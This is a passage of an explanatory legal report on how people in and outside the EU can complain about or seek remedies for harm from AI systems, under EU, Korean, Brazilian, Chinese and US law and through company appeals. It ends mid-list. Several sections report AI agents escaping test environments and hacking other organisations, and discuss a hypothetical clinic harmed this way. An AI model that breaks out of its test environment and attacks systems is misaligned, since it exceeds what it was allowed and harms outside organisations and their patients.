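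Anyone can publicise breaches that are visible from outside. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found 39 training-data summaries published by model providers and estimated that 20 were missing. Later that month the Commission questioned companies that had not published theirs. The count may have made no difference, since the Commission could have noticed the missing summaries itself. This method would not work for safety testing, because outsiders cannot tell from a developer's website how carefully it tested a model.

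A complaint about a system can sometimes lead to scrutiny of the developer's safety decisions as well. The new ban on sexual images also covers systems that were not made for the purpose, if they foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The recitals of the July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex list cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output as possible precautions. A woman who finds such an image of herself, made with a developer's own chatbot, could therefore file through the general tool, and the AI Office would have to examine how the developer trained and guarded its model. This works only where the Act has a rule about the system that matches the harm, and it has no obvious one for the clinic's case.

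### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

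One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined the office's informal talks, according to Mondaq.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said that in December 2026 the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. They expected a decision that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

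These cases closely resemble that of the hypothetical clinic in Manila and raise the same legal problem. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not models in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. The Commission also asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. On that reading, the Act would help the Manila clinic only if the same agent had also caused trouble in Europe.

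The October requests followed the companies' own disclosures and the experts' advice, so they provide little evidence of whether a complaint can start an investigation. The Commission's web pages for the three channels don't give the number of complaints received.

The AI Office's limited staff is a serious constraint. In July 2026 it had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wants 38 more staff, but this depends on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is reasonable for reducing the largest risks, but people with complaints about less prominent systems would wait longer. A delay would not necessarily prevent a fine, because the October draft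 would give the Commission five years to impose one in cases about AI systems. Rijo explains that certain investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years.

The possible fines are large enough to get a company's attention:

| Breach | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned AI system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| Most other duties of providers and deployers of AI systems | €15 million or 3% |
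| Duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading a national authority | €7.5 million or 1% |

For small companies, the limit is usually the lower of the two amounts. A model developer with €20 billion in yearly sales could owe up to €600 million, but none of it would go to the person who complained. The rules on fines for AI systems help affected people indirectly, because an authority that sets a fine must consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, and what the company did to reduce that damage. A company under investigation therefore has some reason to settle with the people affected, and a complainant should describe her loss in detail even though the authority cannot compensate her.

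Whether the EU will use these powers against US companies depends partly on politics. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences.

### The stronger complaint under data protection law

If an AI system used the complainant's personal data, the GDPR gives her a better way to complain than the AI Act does. Under Article 77, she can complain to a data protection authority, which must investigate to an appropriate extent and tell her the outcome. She can take the authority to court if it rejects her complaint or if she hears nothing about progress or the outcome within three months.

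In joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22, decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice explained how far that second right goes. A court had released two insolvent people from their remaining debts. Germany's public insolvency register deleted records of such releases after six months, but the credit agency SCHUFA kept its copies for three years. When SCHUFA refused their requests to delete the copies, the two complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which saw nothing unlawful.

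After they sued, the Court of Justice held that national courts must be able to review an authority's binding decision on a complaint in full, including its substance. It rejected the authority's argument that a complaint was much like a petition, so a court could check that the authority had dealt with it and reported the outcome, but not whether it had decided correctly. The Court also held that SCHUFA could not keep the data for longer than the public register did.

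A complaint under Article 85 is close to a petition, which is how the failed argument in that case described a GDPR complaint. But even under the GDPR, a complainant cannot insist on a particular penalty. The Court held in a later case, C-768/21, that an authority need not impose a fine or other measure for every breach it finds.

Complaints can take a long time to resolve even where people have strong legal rights. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained to Austria's data protection authority about OpenAI on behalf of a public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI had said that it could not correct the error. The Austrian authority passed the case to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI had made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users. In March 2025 the Irish authority told the news site TechCrunch that it was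 still handling the complaint. The three-month rule is of limited help in such cases because an authority can satisfy it by reporting progress.

The Nairobi applicant should therefore send two complaints, one under each law, and put most of her effort into the GDPR complaint. It can cover the employer's failure to answer her questions and can lead to a decision she can challenge. The clinic is in a worse position because its main loss does not come from misuse of its own personal data.

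### Where to claim compensation

None of these authorities awards damages, so a person who wants compensation normally has to sue or settle. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial and non-financial harm from unlawful use of their data. A rejected job applicant may also have a claim under discrimination law, but she should check the deadline for it at once, because it can expire long before an authority answers her complaint.

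The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made lawsuits over AI easier by helping claimants obtain evidence and, under certain conditions, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which left such claims to the differing laws of the member states.

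The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

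The directive is mainly for people who are injured, or whose property is damaged, by a defective product. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data. A job rejection is none of these, so the directive does not help the applicant. The clinic cannot use it either, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A patient who received the wrong treatment because the records were gone would have a more plausible claim, if the agent counts as a product on the EU market.

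## Rights of people outside the European Union

The Nairobi applicant can use the rights to an explanation and to complain only if EU law protects people in Kenya. The AI Act and the GDPR have different rules on territorial scope, and the GDPR's rules are more favorable to her.

### Whom the AI Act covers

Article 2(1) of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, lists those to whom the Act applies. These entries matter most to people abroad:

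| Entry | Who | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based | A US company that sells access to its model in Germany |
| (b) | Deployers established or located in the EU | The German employer |
| (c) | Providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone uses the system's output in the EU | An agency in Nairobi that ranks candidates for the German employer |
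| (g) | Affected persons "located in the Union" | A rejected applicant who lives in Berlin |

The remaining entries cover importers, distributors, product manufacturers and the representatives whom foreign providers appoint in the EU.

A provider must offer its system in the EU to fall under entry (a), but it doesn't need a European office. Offering online access there is enough, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). If a Berlin firm sold a credit-scoring tool only to banks in Kenya, and the banks used it only there, the Act wouldn't cover the firm or the banks, and the Kenyans whom the tool scored would have no rights under it.

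Entry (c) stops companies from avoiding the Act by moving work abroad. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of an EU company that outsources recruitment to a contractor in another country. The contractor's AI system must still comply. The Act is less clear about output that reaches the EU by accident. Article 2 requires only that the output "is used" in the EU, while recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there. A Nairobi credit-scoring firm could rely on the recital if one of its scores reached a European lender without its knowledge. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026), a study of four African countries, lists the meaning of "used" among the questions that still need careful interpretation.

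### Complaints and explanations from abroad

The Act binds the German employer under entry (b). It is unclear whether someone in Kenya can invoke the Act, because entry (g) mentions only affected persons in the EU.

A person outside the European Union can probably complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, which is open to "any natural or legal person". Article 2 lists who the Act applies to, but that list does not seem to limit who can complain. For example, a trade union in Berlin may certainly complain about an employer, although the union is not on the list unless an AI system affects the union itself. A complaint also only gives the authority information about a company that the Act already binds, so the complainant's address makes little difference to the authority's work. The European Commission sets no residence condition for using the AI Office's complaints tool.

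The right to an explanation is harder for people outside the EU to claim. Article 86 gives it to "any affected person", but entry (g) in Article 2's list of who the Act covers limits "affected persons" to people in the EU. Yusifli (2024), in *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, reads entry (g) as confining the Act to workers in the EU, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the scope in similar terms. The rest of the list supports this narrow reading. Other entries already cover deployers, who have the duty to explain, so entry (g) would have little purpose unless it limited who holds the right. According to recital 22, the rule on output is also meant to protect people located in the EU.

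The argument for a broad reading begins with the word "any". Yusifli herself thinks the wording of Articles 85 and 86 might help workers abroad if their company has a presence in the EU. The recital on explanations, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, requires the AI system to fall within the Act's scope but sets no condition on where the person is. Visas are probably the best example for the broad reading, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that help authorities examine visa applications, and most applicants are still abroad. On the narrow reading, few of them could ask why a system had counted against them. A defender of that reading could answer that the same entry covers asylum and residence permits, which people often apply for from inside the EU.

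The EU Court of Justice has not settled which reading is correct. The narrow reading fits Article 2 better, so the employer will probably rely on it. Nationality is irrelevant on either reading, so a Kenyan student in Munich has the right, while a German citizen who applies from Nairobi has the same problem as the applicant. Someone who flew to Germany for an interview could reasonably argue that she was "located" there.

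### Security uses and foreign governments

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes foreign systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work. If a German intelligence service hired a company to sift intercepted messages with AI, a Kenyan whose messages the system flagged could not use the Act against the service or the company.

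The word "exclusively" narrows the AI Act's national security exclusion. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a face recognition system sold for both police work and national security must meet the Act's requirements, although an intelligence agency's use of it for national security remains exempt. The Act also covers ordinary police work and the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, whose work affects many foreigners.

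Human rights groups are concerned that governments might label ordinary policing as national security to avoid the Act's bans, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act*. The guidelines cite rulings in which the Court of Justice limited the term to activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice do not count, and a state cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. These rulings help only people who know about the AI system and can get the matter before a court.

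Another exclusion covers foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI when cooperating with the EU or its member states on law enforcement or justice. Suppose a US agency matches the face of a man in Manila to a photograph and sends the result to German police under a US-German agreement. The Act does not bind the US agency if it offers adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The market surveillance authorities responsible for law enforcement assess whether it does. The German police remain responsible for how they use the match, so the man would do better to complain about them.

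These exclusions don't affect the Malaysian data-centre operator. Even if US officials used AI to assess its licence application, they used the output in Washington, so none of the entries in Article 2 would apply.

### How far the GDPR reaches

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR covers any processing of personal data "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. Recital 14 confirms that the protection applies whatever a person's nationality or place of residence. A German company that rejects a Kenyan applicant therefore owes her the same duties as it owes a German applicant, even if its screening software runs on a server in Virginia.

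Article 3(2) covers companies without an establishment in the EU only when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor people's behaviour there, so whether it applies depends on where the person is.

AI developers can easily keep most of the world's population outside both Article 3(1) and Article 3(2) of the GDPR. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for its European users, while people in most other places deal with a US company. If ChatGPT falsely says that a teacher in Nairobi has a criminal record, Article 3(2) does not cover her because she is not in the EU. To rely on Article 3(1), she would have to show that OpenAI processed her data in the context of the Irish company's activities, even though that company serves European users.

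A Kenyan teacher could argue that EU law covers ChatGPT's use of her data because European subscriptions help pay for the service. In *Google Spain* (C-131/12), decided in 2014 under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice held that EU law covered Google's US-run search engine because a Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for it. But the man in that case lived in Spain and complained about search results there. A court would probably want a closer connection between the business of OpenAI's Irish company and the teacher's data.

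Companies understand that it matters which subsidiary is responsible for a user. Before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, Facebook's Irish company was responsible for users almost everywhere outside the United States and Canada. Facebook then moved about 1.5 billion people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to its US company. Their service hardly changed, but they could no longer use their simplest argument for European protection, which was that an Irish company was responsible for them.

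### Results for the applicant and the clinic

The applicant has full rights under the GDPR, and her complaint goes to the data protection authority of the German state where the employer is based. She can probably also complain about the employer under the AI Act. Her right to an explanation under the Act's Article 86 is already disputed for existing tools, and it is even more doubtful because she is in Kenya.

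Whether EU law applies depends on who rejected her. If she had applied to the employer's Kenyan subsidiary, and staff there had chosen the tool and made the decision, EU law would probably not apply. It might still apply if the German headquarters had processed her data or used the score. She should therefore check which company is named in the job advertisement, the privacy notice and the rejection.

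A clinic outside the European Union has almost no recourse under the EU AI Act if a US company's AI agent accidentally escapes a test and affects it. The clinic may send a complaint to Europe, but it would struggle to name a rule that the company broke. Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to collect data. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

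The clinic would have a somewhat better argument if the agent ran on a model that the company already sold in Europe, because the company would have continuing duties for that model. Even then, the clinic would have to point to an effect on the EU market. The GDPR does not help either, because a US company ran the test and the patients were not in the EU. This would change only if a European subsidiary had taken part.

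### What they can use at home

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 applies to foreign companies that process the data of people located in Kenya. The Act restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and lets people ask for a new decision that is not fully automated. The applicant can complain to Kenya's Data Commissioner, who has 90 days to investigate. This may be her easiest complaint to file, because she can do it in English and without a German lawyer.

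Enforcement is harder. If the employer has no staff or property in Kenya, the commissioner will have the same trouble as the European authorities that fined Clearview AI. Okoro and Radeljić found that existing laws in Kenya and the other three countries gave regulators a useful basis but did not settle who was responsible for a vendor's AI system or who could obtain evidence about it.

Philippine data protection rules require the clinic to notify the National Privacy Commission and its patients within 72 hours if it has reason to believe that an outsider obtained sensitive data and that this creates a real risk of serious harm. The clinic can also report the US company to the commission and the police. Philippine courts can hear cybercrime cases when the damage occurs in the country, but a prosecutor would probably struggle to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in.

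### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Some countries have added general AI laws to their data protection rules. Park (2026) lists Peru and Vietnam among them in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a paper about South Korea. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

The Korean law defines affected persons, and its general principles include a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. But the law attaches no procedure to this principle. Park found that the duties companies must carry out mostly protect "users", meaning whoever receives an AI product or service.

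If one company develops a hiring tool, another resells it, and an employer uses it to reject a job applicant, the EU's AI Act gives both the developer and the employer duties meant to protect the applicant. Under the Korean science ministry's guidelines, the employer is the user, so the developer and the reseller have to protect the employer. The applicant is classed as an affected person, and nobody owes the applicant these duties.

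The rules on impact assessments are the exception. Companies that provide high-impact AI, roughly the Korean counterpart of high-risk systems, only have to make an effort to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, and the ministry cannot punish them if they don't.

The category of high-impact AI has also shrunk. The statutory list includes judgments about employment and loans, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The ministry's guidelines limit the employment entry to fully automated hiring, so an employer can avoid that entry by involving a person in the decision.

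Park, who sits on the presidential council for AI strategy, thinks the ministry misread the law. The law regulates businesses that provide products or services "by use of" AI, and he argues that this phrase fits an employer more naturally than a reseller. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the council has called for the law to be amended. Korean civil-society groups had criticised the law's weak remedies before it took effect, according to APC (2025), a network that campaigns for digital rights. In November 2026, the journalist 김 (2026) reported similar criticism in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, that the law lacked adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating people when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident. A clinic in Seoul would therefore have some of the same problems as the one in Manila.

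People can still complain to the science minister, who may open an investigation, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. For at least the first year, the ministry is investigating only exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations (Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*). A rejected applicant in Seoul would have to persuade officials that her case was that serious. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer, but an order to suspend a service would be a much greater threat.

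The law applies to foreign companies too, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) confirms, when their conduct abroad affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any of these conditions, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year.
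- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year.
- It had an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.
- The ministry has fined it for disobeying an order to stop or correct something.

OpenAI and Google met the criteria for having to appoint a representative in South Korea when the country's AI law took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The representative deals with the government on the company's behalf and has no general duty to handle complaints from the public. The rule is still worth copying because it gives officials someone in the country to send an order to.

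The Korean law does not cover AI used only for defence or national security. The national AI strategy committee decided in November 2026 to pursue separate legislation for this field (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Parliament has not yet passed that legislation, so it is unclear whether foreigners will be able to complain under it.

### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's bill PL 2338/2023, as the Senate approved it in December 2024, would let people affected by a high-risk system's decision ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. A rejected applicant in São Paulo could then challenge the result itself, which Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not allow. The bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies when Park described it in 2026, and the deputies can change it.

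The Senate's text is less clear about foreign developers. It sets rules for AI systems "in Brazil", without a detailed list like the one in Article 2 of the EU's Act, and it does not appear to require them to appoint a local representative, as Korea's law does. Its exclusion for systems developed and used solely for national defence is narrower than the EU's, which also covers national security.

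Brazil's general data protection law lets Brazilians request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, but it does not guarantee that a human will do the review. The law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Brazil, so a user in São Paulo has a clearer claim against a US developer under Brazilian law than under the GDPR.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

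The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. People must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially influenced. Where relevant, they must also be able to contest the use of the system itself, which could help the French benefit recipient who understands her score but objects to being scored at all.

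The treaty enters into force three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025. Ratification can be slow because states may have to change their laws first. Switzerland, for example, planned to have a draft bill ready by the end of 2026, according to Park. The United States signed in 2024, but a signature alone does not oblige it to provide these remedies.

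The convention binds states, so it applies to a foreign developer only through the law of a country that has joined. It does not require developers to appoint local representatives. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks in another way. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence.

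Countries outside Europe can join the convention, so Kenya or the Philippines could use it as a basis for new domestic rights. Their citizens would still have to bring cases under national law, because the convention does not create an international body to hear individual complaints.

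## Complaining to the developer or in its home country

A foreigner whose own authorities cannot act against a developer can still complain to the company or in the country where it is based. For frontier AI systems, this usually means using an online form or going to a US agency or court, or a Chinese equivalent.

### Appeals for account holders

The large developers let people appeal restrictions on their accounts. Users can appeal to OpenAI by email or through customer support, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). OpenAI asks for the account's user and organisation IDs. Anthropic's appeal form opens only for people logged in to the banned account, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. Google similarly has the owner of a disabled account sign in to start an appeal. The Chinese developer DeepSeek restores access if it finds an objection valid, a decision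 its *DSeek Terms of Use* leave to its "sole discretion".

None of these companies reserves appeals for its own country's citizens, but location can matter. Anthropic bans accounts that people create in countries it does not serve. A developer who needed a proxy for a stable connection in their region suspected that Google had restricted their account because the proxy kept changing their network address (*Appeal Regarding False Positive ToS Flag on Developer Account*, a post on a Google forum). An appeal to a company also cannot reverse a government's decision. In June 2026 Anthropic halted access to its most powerful AI after the US government barred all non-US users (Good Morning America, *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model*, 2026).

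Few appeals against account bans succeed at Anthropic. In the second half of 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 3% of appeals and one ban in 850. The low rate could mean that most bans were correct, or that reviewers rarely disagree with the original decision. Only an outside check of a sample of cases could show which. An unverified complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, illustrates the second possibility. The user, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs, says they lost their account for "cyber abuse" after pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT. They say OpenAI rejected their appeal with what looked like a standard message and refused to consider another.

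A customer who wants to take the matter further is bound by the contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company suspend access without notice and, as far as the law allows, limit its liability to a user to the greater of $100 or six months' fees. Disputes that do not go to arbitration must go to San Francisco courts, according to a copy of the May 2026 terms in ConductAtlas' *Claude.ai Terms of Service*. These limits bind people who accepted the terms. The Manila clinic never did, so the $100 limit does not apply to its claim, though it also has no account to appeal about.

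### Reports about someone else's use

What another user does with a model can also harm people. Suppose a man in Lagos finds a shared chatbot conversation that falsely describes him as a fraudster. He can use the form in OpenAI's *Report Content*, which asks for a link to the material and an explanation of why it is illegal. OpenAI accepts reports about shared conversations, customised chatbots, advertisements and forum posts. It can block the link or close the user's account. It normally confirms that it has received a report, but promises to tell the sender about any action only "as appropriate".

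Anthropic also takes reports from members of the public under its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. People can ask it to remove shared conversations or restrict a model's output. For safety problems, it asks for enough detail to reproduce the fault. A user who has found a way around a safeguard can provide that detail, but a clinic that sees only the damage to its own network probably cannot.

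Neither company offers compensation through its reporting page. Reporting also works badly once material has left the developer's service. For example, OpenAI can disable a shared link, but it cannot delete a copy that someone has posted elsewhere.

Some foreigners have additional channels because their own countries require them. OpenAI has one form for UK users who think it has broken the UK Online Safety Act and another for users who live in Australia. Anthropic's Australian users can complain about breaches of online safety standards to the company and to the country's eSafety Commissioner, according to Anthropic's *Report a Concern Australian DIS Standard Compliance*. Governments can therefore use the law to get better company channels for their residents, at least if companies take their regulators seriously.

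### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known outside appeal body that a technology company pays for. Facebook, Instagram and Threads users in any country can appeal to it after Meta has made a final decision. The Board accepts appeals from people whose posts Meta removed and from people who reported posts that Meta left up. An AI developer could copy the second kind of appeal and let the man in Lagos challenge a refusal to act on his report.

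Meta must carry out the Board's decision about a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the Board's wider policy recommendations, but it may reject them. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board chooses which cases to hear and takes very few. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and decided around 50 cases. For most people, an appeal is a way to draw attention to a problem but is unlikely to lead to a ruling on their own case.

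Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back after a decision it dislikes, but it can decline to add more. In May 2026 it paid in more money to keep the Board running through 2028 but did not disclose the amount, according to Particle.news' *Meta Provides Extra Funding to Oversight Board to Secure Operations Through 2028* (2026).

Meta's interest in the Board may depend on politics. In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, the law professor Kate Klonick recalls that Mark Zuckerberg once thought having the Board was both right and in his interest, at a time when technology companies felt more vulnerable to US regulators. If she is right, a company is most likely to accept an independent reviewer when it fears a government will otherwise impose one.

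The Board wants a larger role. It was planning a pilot on account suspensions, but its co-chair Paolo Carozza said it was too soon to know whether this would become a regular appeals process (Engadget, *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*). It has also begun to study AI models. It tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found some of them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression (Oversight Board, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*). Its next project is industry guidance on chatbots for teenagers (Oversight Board, *Governing Chatbots for 13*, 2026).

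So far no other company has publicly shown interest in working with the Board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The Board could test models without permission because anyone can type questions into them. But to hear appeals, it would need the developer to share its records and promise to obey the Board's rulings.

### Complaints to US agencies

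The main US consumer protection agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. Foreigners can report a US company to it, including through econsumer.gov, a site that consumer agencies from many countries run together. The FTC received 6.47 million reports in 2024 and does not process or respond to them individually, as Meyer (2025) points out in *Complaints.gov*. Investigators use the reports mainly to find patterns.

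The FTC Act covers practices that harm people abroad if important conduct took place in the United States, and it expressly allows restitution to foreign victims. These provisions expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews them. The FTC has also had fewer ways to obtain money since the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it could not use its quickest court procedure to do so. A foreigner might share in a settlement but cannot make the agency start a case.

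State attorneys general can also sue companies for unfair business practices. The California attorney general is the obvious choice for complaints about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have their headquarters in the state. The office represents the public, not the person who complains, so it may use a person's evidence without seeking anything for that person. California has a separate channel for reporting AI safety incidents.

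Choosing an agency can be difficult even for Americans. Meyer counted at least 176 federal and state bodies that take consumer complaints, each with its own form. Only one, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives companies a systematic way to reply and publishes individual complaints. It forwards each complaint to the company, which has about two weeks to investigate and respond. In 2024 companies returned at least $93 million to people who had complained. This process is a good model for AI complaints because it gets people an answer without requiring the agency to decide every dispute. But the CFPB covers only consumer finance, its future is uncertain, and companies first check whether the person is a customer, which would rule out the clinic.

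### Suing a US company from abroad

Foreigners may sue in US courts, and jurisdiction over a company is usually easy to establish where it is headquartered or incorporated. A foreign plaintiff can use a state court, or a federal court if the claim against a US company exceeds $75,000. Each side normally pays its own lawyers whatever the result, so losing is less expensive than in many countries. Some lawyers work for a share of any compensation.

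The usual obstacle is *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court dismiss a case because a court elsewhere is more suitable. The company must show that another court is available and adequate. The judge then considers where the witnesses and evidence are, which law applies, and which country has the greater interest in the dispute. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a case about a plane crash in Scotland, the Supreme Court held that a foreigner's choice of a US court deserves less weight than an American's. It also held that less favourable law abroad is normally not a good reason to keep the case.

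A court in a company's home country can send foreigners' cases back to their own courts, as happened after the Bhopal disaster. Gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India in 1984, and victims sued the US company Union Carbide in New York. The court sent the cases to India on the condition that the company accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, far less than the government had claimed.

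Victims of human rights abuses could once also use the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims for violations of international law. From 1980, people used it to sue over torture and other abuses abroad. The Supreme Court gradually narrowed the statute. In 2004 it allowed judges to recognise new kinds of claim only with great caution, and it later excluded conduct outside the United States and suits against foreign companies.

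In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ended almost all such claims. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco designed a surveillance system which Chinese authorities used to find, arrest and torture them. They said Cisco's engineers did much of the work in California and later added video surveillance that worked with face recognition. The case is therefore a close precedent for claims that a US developer helped a foreign government repress people with AI.

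On 23 June 2026 the Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that only Congress should create new rights to sue, and that these cases inevitably interfere with foreign policy. Judges may no longer recognise new claims under the statute, so nobody can be liable for helping to commit such violations either. The majority kept three historical claims, which concern piracy, ambassadors and safe conduct. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had overruled the 2004 decision without admitting it.

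The plaintiffs also lost under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1991 to let victims sue torturers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a person who merely assists torture does not "subject" someone to it. Only Justice Sotomayor dissented on this point.

The ruling deprives plaintiffs of leverage to settle. Few had ever won a final judgment, but, as the majority acknowledged, many more had obtained large settlements because companies wanted to end the cases. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) describes such suits as expensive to defend whatever their merits. Other defendants quickly cited the decision. In July, CACI (2026), a military contractor that a jury had ordered to pay $42 million to three former Abu Ghraib detainees, argued that the ruling also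 barred the claims against it.

*Cisco* does not affect claims under ordinary law, such as negligence or breach of contract. These claims suit the clinic's case better anyway, because an accidental break-in would hardly have counted as a violation of international law.

### China's complaint rules

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI explicitly require providers to handle complaints, which US federal law does not. Under Article 15, providers must set up an easily accessible complaints channel, publish their procedure and response times, deal with complaints promptly and report the result. Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities if a service breaks the rules. Article 11 requires providers to handle requests from individuals to see, correct or delete their personal information.

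The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A woman in Nairobi who uses a Chinese chatbot can write to the company's complaints address, and the company may well handle her message like any other. But she would struggle to show that the Measures oblige it to answer, particularly if it runs a separate service for users abroad. If a Chinese company damaged the clinic's network while testing an agent internally, the Measures would probably not apply.

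China's Personal Information Protection Law is more useful to foreigners because it covers personal data processed in China, whatever the person's nationality. It gives people the right to see and correct their data, to sue if a company refuses, and to demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them. If a Chinese company stores the Nairobi user's conversations on servers in China, she has a good argument that this law protects her.

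A lawsuit would be harder. As of January 2025, DeepSeek's terms required users to try to settle disputes amicably before suing, and to sue in Hangzhou, where it is registered, under mainland Chinese law, according to Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek Legal Considerations for Enterprise Users* (2025). Foreigners have broadly the same procedural rights as Chinese citizens, but they must have documents from abroad translated into Chinese and often formally certified. Few people would find this worth the cost over a lost account.

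### OECD National Contact Points

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has guidelines on how multinational companies should behave. More than 50 governments have endorsed them, and each must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and hears complaints about companies. The United States, Germany, South Korea and Brazil take part, but China, Kenya, Malaysia and the Philippines do not.

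People and organisations from any country can file a complaint, even if their own government does not take part. They normally file with the office in the country where the problem occurred or, if that country has none, with the office in the company's home country. They do not need a contract with the company. A 2023 revision made clear that companies should also look for and address harm connected with the technology they develop, sell or use.

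A complaint goes through these steps:

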